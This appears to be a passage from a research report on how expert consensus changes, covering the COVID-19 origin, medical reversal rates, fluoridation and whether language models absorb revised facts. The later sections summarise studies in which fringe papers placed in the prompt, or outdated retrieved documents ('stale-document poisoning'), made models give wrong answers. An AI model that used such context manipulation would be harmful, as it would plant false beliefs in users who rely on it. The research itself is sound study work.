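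Four of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper also co-wrote the study of the two lineages. The later study uses different data, so it adds evidence, but a modeller shouldn't count the two papers as the views of separate groups of experts.

### The case for a laboratory accident

The Wuhan Institute of Virology was a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. It did some of this work at biosafety level 2, which critics and some of its collaborators later considered too low. In 2018 the institute, EcoHealth Alliance and researchers in North Carolina proposed DEFUSE, a project that included inserting furin cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The Pentagon's research agency refused to fund it. When the proposal leaked in September 2021, Holmes told his co-authors that it was "very striking" for such a virus to appear in a city named on such a grant, but added that there was still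 no evidence that the laboratory had the virus.

*The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Stefan Anderson, 2026) lists the missing evidence. The institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline in autumn 2019. On 3 January 2020 China's health commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples. At least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019 gave samples, but only about 20 sequences have reached researchers abroad. China later refused a WHO plan that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories.

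The main objection is that no one has shown the institute held a close ancestor of the virus. A different team found the nearest known relative in caves in Laos. *SARS-CoV-2 does not infect pigs, but this has to be verified regularly* adds that contact tracing found no link between early patients and the institute's staff, that the staff tested negative for antibodies in March 2020, and that the virus tends to lose its furin cleavage site when grown by the usual laboratory methods. A 2023 US intelligence report found no direct evidence of an incident at the institute, according to ThePrint's *No direct evidence linking Covid-19 and 'incident' at China's Wuhan lab*.

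Some of these objections depend on the institute's own catalogue and tests, which outsiders can't audit. The missing animal has a similar explanation, because officials cleared the market before anyone had tested the animals. Investigators without access to the records probably wouldn't have found the ancestor even if a leak happened, and they probably wouldn't have found the animal even if a spillover happened, so neither gap is much evidence about which hypothesis is true.

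### Where judgement stands

WHO's advisory group of 27 experts spent more than three years on the question. Its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) calls natural spillover the "best supported hypothesis" but leaves the origin "inconclusive" until more data are available. The group found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation followed by a leak, but couldn't rule out an accident.

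Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked experts how likely they thought different origins were. They invited 1,138 people, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. On average, these experts put the probability of natural spillover at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. A quarter were at least 96% sure of a natural origin, but one in five gave other origins a probability of 50% or more, and 51% saw major gaps in the research. The low response rate may have skewed these figures. The researchers also left out China and other countries without political freedom to protect participants from pressure.

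A month later, Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reported that more than 50 people with strong forecasting records had, after months of discussion, put the probability of natural spillover at 74%.

US intelligence agencies are more divided. The CIA moved to the laboratory side in January 2025 without any new intelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported.

| Who | When | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
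|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four US agencies | 2023 | Natural | Low |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory | Low |
| FBI | 2023 | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Experts surveyed by Ackerman and colleagues | February 2024 | Natural | 77% on average |
| Good Judgment's forecasters | March 2024 | Natural | 74% |
| CIA | January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Natural | Inconclusive |

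The US official position became more certain in 2026 without stronger evidence to support it. In June the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The release presented a laboratory origin as fact and gave no level of confidence. It included a 2020 assessment that conditions at the Wuhan institute could have allowed a leak. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* acknowledges that this assessment did not conclude that a leak had happened. Fauci declined to answer questions more than a hundred times at a Senate hearing in July. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, now thinks a leak is more likely, but he says that no one in the United States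 knows for sure. Michigan Public found that virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than the agencies and mostly favour an animal origin.

### "Unknown" as an entry

An answer key that allows only "true" and "false" has no correct entry for this question. It needs to allow "unknown", with a credence (a probability from 0 to 1) for each possibility and a date. For example:

> The origin of SARS-CoV-2 is unknown. In estimates published in February 2024, 168 experts on average gave natural spillover a probability of 0.77, a research accident 0.21, and other origins 0.02. These estimates should be reconsidered if China releases early samples or laboratory records.

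Without the credence, a model might treat "unknown" as even odds. Fauci noted in his diary that two explanations can both be possible without being equally likely (Michigan Public, 2026). The entry must also give the source of the number. The experts' average probability for natural spillover was 77%, but their median was 90%, because a minority gave very low figures. Using the median lowers the chance of any other origin from 23% to 10%.

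The date shows that the survey is older than the Cell study, the advisory group's report and the 2026 documents. A modeller would then know to check whether these change much, and might decide that they don't.

The claim that the virus was engineered needs its own entry, with a lower credence than the claim that it came from a research accident of any kind. Facebook's rule concerned engineering, but the public argument often treated the two claims as the same. A claim also shouldn't be marked "unknown" just because somebody disputes it. Facebook's list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, but researchers have compared very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link. No comparable evidence exists for the origin of COVID-19.

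### Scoring people on an open question

Suppose a quiz from early 2021 has a question about where the virus came from, with "nature" as the only correct answer. About a fifth of the experts whom Ackerman and colleagues later surveyed would have risked failing. Someone who thinks a natural origin 55% likely gets the same mark as someone certain of it, while someone who thinks it 45% likely counts as ignorant.

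The error also affects estimates of policy support. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the government should strictly limit experiments on dangerous viruses. Of the 600 who believe the virus came from nature, 300 say yes. Of the 400 who suspect it came from a laboratory, 320 say yes. Reported support is 62%. If the difference between the groups comes entirely from their beliefs about the origin, a model's estimate of informed support would be 50% if it treats a natural origin as fact and 80% if it treats a laboratory origin as fact.

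| Entry in the key | Estimated informed support |
|---|---|
| Natural origin is true | 50% |
| Laboratory origin is true | 80% |

A modeller who used the first entry would report that ignorance had raised support by 12 points, while one who copied ODNI's position in 2026 would report that ignorance had lowered it by 18. Their results would differ even though the public's values are the same in both cases and neither modeller knows where the virus came from.

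The example's numbers are invented, but beliefs about the origin affect what people want. When Ackerman and colleagues asked experts to imagine that a research accident had caused the pandemic, 74% said it would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection in future. For a confirmed natural origin, 46% said so. Uncertainty also affects preferences. Someone who thinks an accident only 20% likely may still want strict limits, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

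Marking the lab-leak answer wrong in a general knowledge quiz can also distort estimates of informed preferences on unrelated issues. In a four-item quiz, like the one in Ahlstrom-Vij's study of the Brexit referendum, each item is worth a quarter of the score. Republicans in the United States have been more likely than Democrats to suspect a leak, so the item would lower their scores more often. The regression could then wrongly attribute some of their views on taxes or immigration to ignorance.

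A quiz can still test what people know about the origin by asking about documented facts. It can ask whether scientists in Wuhan studied bat coronaviruses before the pandemic (they did), whether anyone has found an infected animal from the market (no one has so far), and whether the earliest known cases clustered around the market (they did). A respondent can know about the clustering without accepting Worobey's explanation for it.

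## Judging how likely a consensus is to be overturned

To estimate how often experts turn out to be wrong, a modeller needs to know how many claims experts have revised out of all those they could have revised. The modeller can't get this rate from dietary fat, macroeconomics, masks and the origin of COVID-19, because people remember these cases for what went wrong. Researchers have tried to measure the rate, mostly in medicine, and their results depend heavily on which claims they include in the total.

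### How often trials contradict medical practice

The most often quoted figure comes from *A decade of reversal* by Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), who read every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. They found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of these (40%), the practice did no better than a lesser treatment or none. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

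The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because the sample behind it leaves out most of the practices that are likely to survive testing. Researchers rarely run trials of practices that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg, and leading journals may prefer surprising results.

Later counts that covered more journals or a single specialty found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which were not yet established and so could not be reversed. Without them, the rate is 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals.

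| Study | Journals | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These studies also use "reversal" more loosely than this report does. They count a trial that contradicts a practice, whether or not experts then changed their minds. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if even a few doctors used it outside trials. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of their 396 reversals, which is 13% of the tests of established practices.

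Some of the reversals are clear. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, but in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were just as common with the stockings as without, and 5% of the stocking group had adverse events compared with 1% of the others. Other reversals are doubtful, such as that of yearly mammograms from about age 40, which is on the list because a trial of 160,921 women found no significant difference in deaths from breast cancer. Those deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. This result is inconclusive, like that of the Danish mask trial, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended routine screening from age 40, though every two years.

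### How long recommendations and reviews last

An answer key is a list of claims, so a study that follows a list of claims over time is a better guide than one that counts trials. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 recommendations from 11 American cardiology guidelines, all from the class that tells doctors a treatment should be given, and looked for each one in the next version of the guideline. They found that 80.0% were still there, 9.2% had been weakened or reversed, and 10.8% had disappeared. <br>

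The share that survived ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another.

Very few of the changes were reversals. The study's summary combines downgrades and reversals, but Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014) reports them separately. The committees downgraded 8.9% of the 619 recommendations and reversed 0.3%, or about two.

Committees were more likely to keep recommendations that had stronger evidence. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of a change were more than three times as high for recommendations not based on several randomised trials.

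This study has gaps too. It covers only the recommendations cardiologists were sure enough of to put in their top class. It also tracks advice, which can change when the facts don't, and a committee may keep a recommendation only because nobody has retested it.

Reviews of evidence seem to go out of date faster. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures. Half lasted 5.5 years without a change in their conclusions, but significant new evidence appeared within two years for 23 of them, and for seven it already existed when they were published. The study counted a change in statistical significance as a signal that a review needed updating. By that rule, the evidence on saturated fat changed between 2020 and 2025, although the estimate stayed almost the same.

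*Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* found that only 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews changed their results and conclusions. But according to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Cochrane had never updated 63% of its 8,141 reviews of treatments, so some old conclusions have survived because nobody has rechecked them.

### What this means for a key of 20 claims

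Suppose that 80% of claims keep their form over six years, and that the risk of change is the same every year. If r is the yearly rate of change, then (1 − r)⁶ = 0.8, so r is about 3.7%. For a key of n independent claims, the chance of at least one change within t years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

With 20 claims and five years, this is about 98%. On average, three or four of the claims will have changed by then.

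The same calculation gives a very different result for reversals. The table uses the cardiology figures and an assumed interval of six years between guideline versions.

| Type of change | Share of claims over six years | Chance of at least one among 20 claims in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, including removal | 20.0% | 98% |
| Downgrade or reversal | 9.2% | 80% |
| Reversal | 0.3% | 5% |

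A modeller should therefore expect to edit the key, mostly by adding doubt or narrowing claims. A key that allows only "true" and "false" can't record these changes.

These figures are rough, since economics or nutrition may not behave like cardiology. The claims in a real key also aren't independent. If several rest on the same theory, one discovery can change all of them at once. That makes both a five-year period with no changes and one with many changes more likely than the formula implies.

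### Laudan and Vickers

Philosophers have a similar dispute about science as a whole. In "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981), Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject. Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, for example, and thought light travelled through an invisible ether. Laudan concluded that a theory's success is not a reliable sign that it is true. Others have drawn the stronger conclusion that today's best theories will probably fail as well.

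The stronger conclusion has the same problem as one drawn from the famous reversals, because Laudan listed failures without counting the successful theories that lasted. His examples are also mostly deep theories about what the world is made of. Physicists gave up the theory of caloric but kept much of what its supporters had measured, and an answer key contains more measured results than deep theories.

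Peter Vickers replies to pessimism about scientific consensus in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He argues that a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He thinks such a community would agree so strongly only if the evidence were overwhelming, so outsiders don't need to judge the evidence for themselves. According to Vickers, no claim that met these tests has ever been overturned.

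His record is impressive if he is right about it, but it can't show that the risk is zero. If a historian checked 100 such claims and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no failures in 100 claims about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A more serious problem is that hardly anyone polled scientists in the past, so the historian has to guess how many would have called a claim a fact. Knowing which claims were later overturned can bias that guess, because it makes the dissenters who turned out to be right easy to find.

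Vickers's tests would have excluded most of the failures in the earlier cases. In 1980, the year of the first federal dietary guidelines, the National Academy of Sciences' Food and Nutrition Board declined to tell healthy people to eat less fat, so the claim about total fat didn't have 95% support. Neither did the claim that masks don't protect the public. Many experts thought there was a substantial chance that COVID-19 originated in an accident.

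Macroeconomics is a less clear case. Economists before 2008 would have looked diverse to a modeller who didn't already suspect that they relied on the same models. But few of them would have called the safety of the financial system a scientific fact, and this would probably have been enough to exclude it from the facts being fixed.

The 5-micron cutoff for airborne particles is the hardest case for Vickers's test. Specialists in hospital infection repeated the cutoff for decades, and a poll of them in 2019 might well have found 95% agreement, but a poll that also included aerosol physicists would not have. The test therefore depends on correctly judging which scientists are relevant, and people got that judgment wrong in this case.

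The tests also exclude too much. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer would surely pass, but voters also need to know about things that would not, such as the size of a tariff's effect on wages or whether replacing saturated fat prevents heart attacks. A modeller still has to decide which of the claims that fail Vickers's tests to trust more than others.

### Warning signs

The earlier cases suggest some signs that a claim may not last.

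| Warning sign | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The claim leaves out the dose, the comparison or the people it covers. | Dietary fat |
| It doesn't rest on several randomised trials. | Early advice on total fat |
| Its supporters share a model, a dataset or a copied source. | Macroeconomic models; the 5-micron cutoff |
| The evidence comes from conditions that may have changed. | The calm after 1984; the fiscal multiplier |
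| A qualified critic has described a specific way it could fail. | Rajan on bankers' pay; physicists on aerosols |
| It is advice worded as a fact. | Masks |
| Experts agreed before anyone had the decisive evidence. | The origin of COVID-19 |

Only the sign about trials has a measured effect, which comes from the cardiology study. The other signs come from cases chosen because something went wrong, and many claims that survived probably showed the same signs. If 5% of claims will be reversed, and a sign appears in 80% of those and 30% of the claims that last, then a claim with the sign has about a 12% chance of reversal. That justifies looking more closely at the claim, but not marking it false.

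### Water fluoridation

Fulay and colleagues treated water fluoridation as one of five settled topics in their 2025 experiment with delegates and trustees. Many water companies add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, and US health authorities recommend a level of 0.7 milligrams per litre. The claim that "fluoridation is safe and effective" shows several of the warning signs. It gives no dose, almost all the evidence is observational, and US officials endorsed the policy in 1950, before the first long-term community studies had finished.

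Conditions have also changed since the early fluoridation studies, because most people now use fluoride toothpaste. A Cochrane review from October 2024 found that studies from 1975 or earlier showed a large benefit for children's teeth. In the few later studies, the estimated benefit was 0.24 fewer baby teeth with decay per child (with an interval from 0.52 fewer to 0.03 more), and Cochrane rated the certainty of this result as low. The claim that fluoridation works has therefore narrowed, much as the claim about dietary cholesterol did.

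The dispute about safety is over whether fluoride lowers children's intelligence. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government research body, concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the recommended level, is associated with lower IQ in children. None of the studies behind this finding came from the United States, and it said there was too little evidence to tell whether the recommended 0.7 milligrams has any effect. In 2025 Rob Warren and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that American students who had grown up with fluoridated water did slightly better on school tests than those who hadn't. This is evidence against a large harm at the usual dose, but the study didn't measure how much fluoride each child had consumed.

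In September 2024 a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an "unreasonable risk" under the law on toxic substances, and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to respond. Chen wrote that he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water harms children, though many people took the ruling that way. The agency normally wants people's exposure to be at least ten times lower than the level known to be hazardous. Even if that level were 4 milligrams, the limit would be 0.4, below what water companies add. His ruling therefore combines evidence with a safety margin, as mask advice did. The agency appealed, but an appeal tests how a judge applied the law, so a modeller would learn little about children's IQ from its outcome.

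Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, while some other states require larger water systems to fluoridate. The American Dental Association still supports the practice, but health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has said he would tell the CDC to stop recommending it. Official positions therefore conflict, but the evidence supports something like this:

| Entry | Status |
|---|---|
| Fluoridation greatly reduced children's tooth decay before fluoride toothpaste was common. | True |
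| Starting fluoridation today reduces decay in baby teeth. | Perhaps slightly; low certainty |
| Fluoride above 1.5 mg per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. | Moderate confidence; cause not established |
| Fluoride at 0.7 mg per litre lowers children's IQ. | Open |
| Governments should fluoridate water. | Leave out |

None of this shows that experts were wrong to support fluoridation, and a small benefit to millions of children may well justify it. But in the experiment, a vote for fluoridation counted as the better-informed one. Someone could accept every entry in this table and still vote against it because they think a benefit of a quarter of a tooth isn't worth even a small risk to a child's development.

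### Whether AI speeds up reversals

The cardiology figures come from guidelines written between 1998 and 2013. If AI now helps researchers find mistakes faster, a key may go out of date sooner than these figures suggest. The clearest evidence so far comes from theoretical computer science, where AI overturned several widely held beliefs in one month.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero. Cleverer methods could make c smaller, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

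In October 2026 OpenAI announced a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n). The result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result two days after the announcement in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, which one of the company's internal models had found. Researchers posted simpler versions within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a further simplification a month later.

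Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch then published some notes he had written two years earlier, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). They describe the hypothesis as "widely believed", along with two others about how fast computers can find three numbers that add up to zero and the shortest routes through a network. His main reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and that he personally believed it. AI has now refuted all three. (A fourth conjecture he liked, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so he counts himself "1-for-4".)

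Many failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem if they all used similar methods, just as economists' agreement was weaker evidence because they shared a model. Still, experts knew that this consensus was about a conjecture. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that "we can't be completely confident" that a stronger version of the hypothesis and similar assumptions are true, though he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon. The consensus would have failed Vickers's tests because experts didn't call the hypothesis a fact.

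Experts who share a belief can also differ greatly in how sure they are. On P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, most experts think that some puzzles whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, gave a 20% chance that this is wrong. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity (2018), thought that estimate was nearly 20 percentage points too high. An answer key that recorded only that both men agree would omit this difference in confidence.

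The refutation also affected many results that assumed the hypothesis. For example, researchers had shown that if the hypothesis was true, the obvious way to search a network for k members who are all connected to each other was essentially the best possible. That conclusion has lost its support, but according to Computational Complexity, it may still be true. An answer key should therefore record which entries depend on which assumptions. When an assumption fails, the modeller can then mark the entries that relied on it as open instead of changing them to false.

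Some claims needed no change. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A claim about how long this method takes on real computers would therefore stay the same.

Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to speed up because a computer can check a proof without waiting for real-world events. The mammography trial had to follow women for more than ten years, and better analysis couldn't have shortened that time. Claims in economics and history fall in between, since researchers can often test them again with existing data. AI could also search for unpublished trials or trace a number like the 5-micron cutoff back to its source. If AI doubled the yearly rate of change to 7.4%, a key of 20 claims would have about six changed entries after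 five years instead of three or four.

AI might also help a modeller notice that a consensus is weakening. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on research into superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists still disagree about why some of them work at unusually high temperatures. The model read about 18,000 highly cited papers from 1950 to 2025 and scored how strongly each supported nine rival explanations. The oldest explanation lost its early dominance, and the shifts in support coincided with discoveries of new kinds of superconductor. Rewording the instructions made little difference to the scores, but switching to another language model made more.

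A modeller could run the same kind of analysis on the literature behind each entry in a key. But Cheng and colleagues chose papers by how often others eventually cited them, which nobody could have known at publication, so an analysis run as papers come out might detect a shift later than theirs did. Such an analysis would also have counted every paper that copied the 5-micron cutoff as further support for it.

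## Testing whether a language model has taken in a changed fact

When expert consensus reverses, a modeller can correct a written answer key in a minute. But training has spread the old claim across a language model's billions of numerical settings, so the only practical way to find out whether that claim still affects the model's answers is to ask it questions. Even then, the model may state the new fact correctly but predict people's preferences as if the old claim were true.

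### How a fact becomes fixed

Older claims have had longer to spread across the web. Most developers keep their training text secret, but OLMo 2's is public. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched it for the titles of Cochrane's medical reviews and found that older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones. This imbalance plausibly makes models repeat old conclusions, since other researchers have found that models memorise text better when it appears more often in their training data, but that link is only an inference.

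The same researchers gave eight models 512 medical questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. There were three possible answers (supported, refuted, or not enough information), so random guessing would have given the outdated verdict a third of the time. The result shows that the questions were hard for these models, but it is weak evidence that the models favour old answers.

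A model's training data also ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, lists cutoffs of January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and June 2025 for GPT-5.4, although both models came out in 2026. Neither could have learned from its training data that the US government began recommending full-fat dairy in January 2026. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the information in some models is much older than their stated cutoff, because developers train on collections of web pages that include many old copies.

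Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, have fixed answers that go out of date. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the listed answers to these questions were outdated. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of them. These figures are approximate because the researchers' method for finding the current answer was right only about 90% of the time.

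An outdated benchmark can make an improvement look like a failure. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used current American cancer guidelines to update a small model in eight different ways, then tested it on an older benchmark. On liver cancer, where 92% of the benchmark's questions still match the guidelines, the best version raised the score from 63% to 82%. On lung cancer, where only 44% still match, the same version lowered the score from 33% to 23%, and all eight versions scored below the original model.

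The much larger models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 85% and 82% on the lung cancer questions. If fewer than half of the answers are still current, these scores are worrying. Either the models gave the old answer to many questions, or the old answer was still the best option available. Grading against fixed answers clearly causes errors. Developers who train or select models by such scores may also push them back towards old claims, but this is an inference, because none of these studies followed a model through that process.

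Rules against misinformation could have a similar effect. A developer could give a model a list of false claims to reject, like Facebook's list that included the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and then fail to update it. This mechanism is also inferred. The nearest evidence is in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), in which Collins, Grote and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. They then asked it whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, a question physicists can't yet answer. Two experts gave the ordinary model's answer 6 and 10 out of 10, and both gave the altered model's confident "yes" 1 out of 10. The papers and instructions were enough to change what the model stated as fact, without any retraining.

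### Outdated pages

Many systems now search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. This can give the model facts from after its training cutoff, but the search may also return an outdated page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without any document, then showed the model one document that had once been correct.

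GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but a single outdated document made it get 74 of them wrong. Two weaker models, from the Qwen and Llama families, switched to a wrong answer 37% and 30% of the time when the document only appeared in the prompt, and 75% and 66% of the time when the prompt also told them to follow it. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were using what they read but failing to tell which documents still applied.

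Adding a current passage doesn't fully offset the harm from an outdated one. *HoH* (2025), another test of outdated information, found that models did substantially worse with both passages than with the current one alone. With only the outdated passage, they could do worse than with no relevant passage at all.

An answer-key entry that a language model will read should give the date on which the old claim stopped applying, as well as the date of the source. In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice for each of 50 reversals, changing only the stated date of the question. The models should have followed the document when the question was dated before the reversal and rejected it when the date was later. With dates alone, their answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model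 switched correctly in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. The two smaller models improved less.

### What models recall about changed guidelines

TempoMed-Bench is the most detailed test of what models retain from training. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built it from successive versions of medical guidelines and describe it in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible answers that were never right, and "I don't know".

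GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and one of the two answers that had never been correct only 3% of the time. Most of the wrong answers it chose had therefore once been correct. GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-5. Smaller models did worse, and some gave the outdated answer to a quarter of the questions.

Accuracy fell gradually as the new guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar pattern. All 12 of their main models were nearly perfect on medical reversals from many years ago, but on recent ones Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o 76%. The recent questions may also have been harder. Still, a modeller shouldn't assume that a model has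 taken in a change just because it happened a year before the cutoff.

Reliance on outdated guidance does not seem to fully explain these results. Guan and colleagues also asked what the older guideline had recommended, naming its year, and the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. A model that simply relied on the old guidance should have answered these questions well.

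To test whether the models ignore the year and give the current answer anyway, the researchers took pairs of old and new recommendations and asked whether each was right as of every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that dated the change correctly would accept the old recommendation until the guideline changed and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in only 4% of cases. In 13% it accepted the new recommendation and rejected the old one whatever the year, and in 78% its answers followed no sensible pattern. Training therefore seems to leave traces of both recommendations without reliable dates.

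A modeller estimating past preferences might want to know what an informed public would have wanted in 2010, when economists still used the old fiscal multiplier. Telling the language model to answer as if it were 2010 probably won't work, because it may use the later figure or switch between the two.

Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that can look up medical papers, but this helped less than one might hope.

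| Model | Search tool | Correct on current guidance | Correct on old guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The changes ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 14, and the biggest gain was on old guidance. On current guidance, which most users care about, scores fell in two of the four combinations. In one failure the researchers examined, the system found the right guideline along with other documents that conflicted with it, and the model chose the wrong answer.

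### Recognising a change and applying it

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take in changed medical recommendations when they don't have to search for the new evidence. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. They showed 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, and scored each response on whether it reflected the change, was clinically correct, and applied the new guidance in full.

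| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 14 models, but it failed to fully apply about a fifth of the revisions. Larger models did better overall, but within each family the gap between recognising a change and applying it barely narrowed as size increased. None of these studies included a GPT-6 model, which might do better.

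Two clinicians checked 300 responses and judged that 144 did not fully apply the revision. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong, while the rest were incomplete but still acceptable. Common omissions included whom the advice covers and how strong it is. A doctor may be able to fill in these details, but they matter more for an estimate of informed preferences because they are the same details that separated the four claims about dietary fat.

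Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract the revisions, verify them and grade the responses. If it misread a guideline, the error could have passed through all three stages. The clinicians found a larger gap than GPT-5 did on the same responses, so the gap is unlikely to be an artefact of the grading.

The researchers studied types of change in detail only for Qwen3-4B, the small model they used for most of their experiments. When one recommendation replaced another, which is the closest match to a reversal, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. When the new guideline only removed a recommendation, the model fully applied 72.0% of the changes. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were only 73 replacements and the differences across all 12 types of change could have been due to chance.

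Old content was most likely to survive when a guideline changed how strong or certain a recommendation was (10.7% of cases, compared with 3.0% when the guideline added something new). Cardiology committees downgraded far more recommendations than they reversed, so the changes a modeller meets most often may also be the ones where a model is more likely to keep some of the old claim.

Telling Qwen3-4B to give priority to the new evidence helped it drop outdated advice. With this instruction, it kept outdated content in 4.3% of responses instead of 5.9%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But full application, which requires working out everything that follows from the new advice, rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the margin of error.

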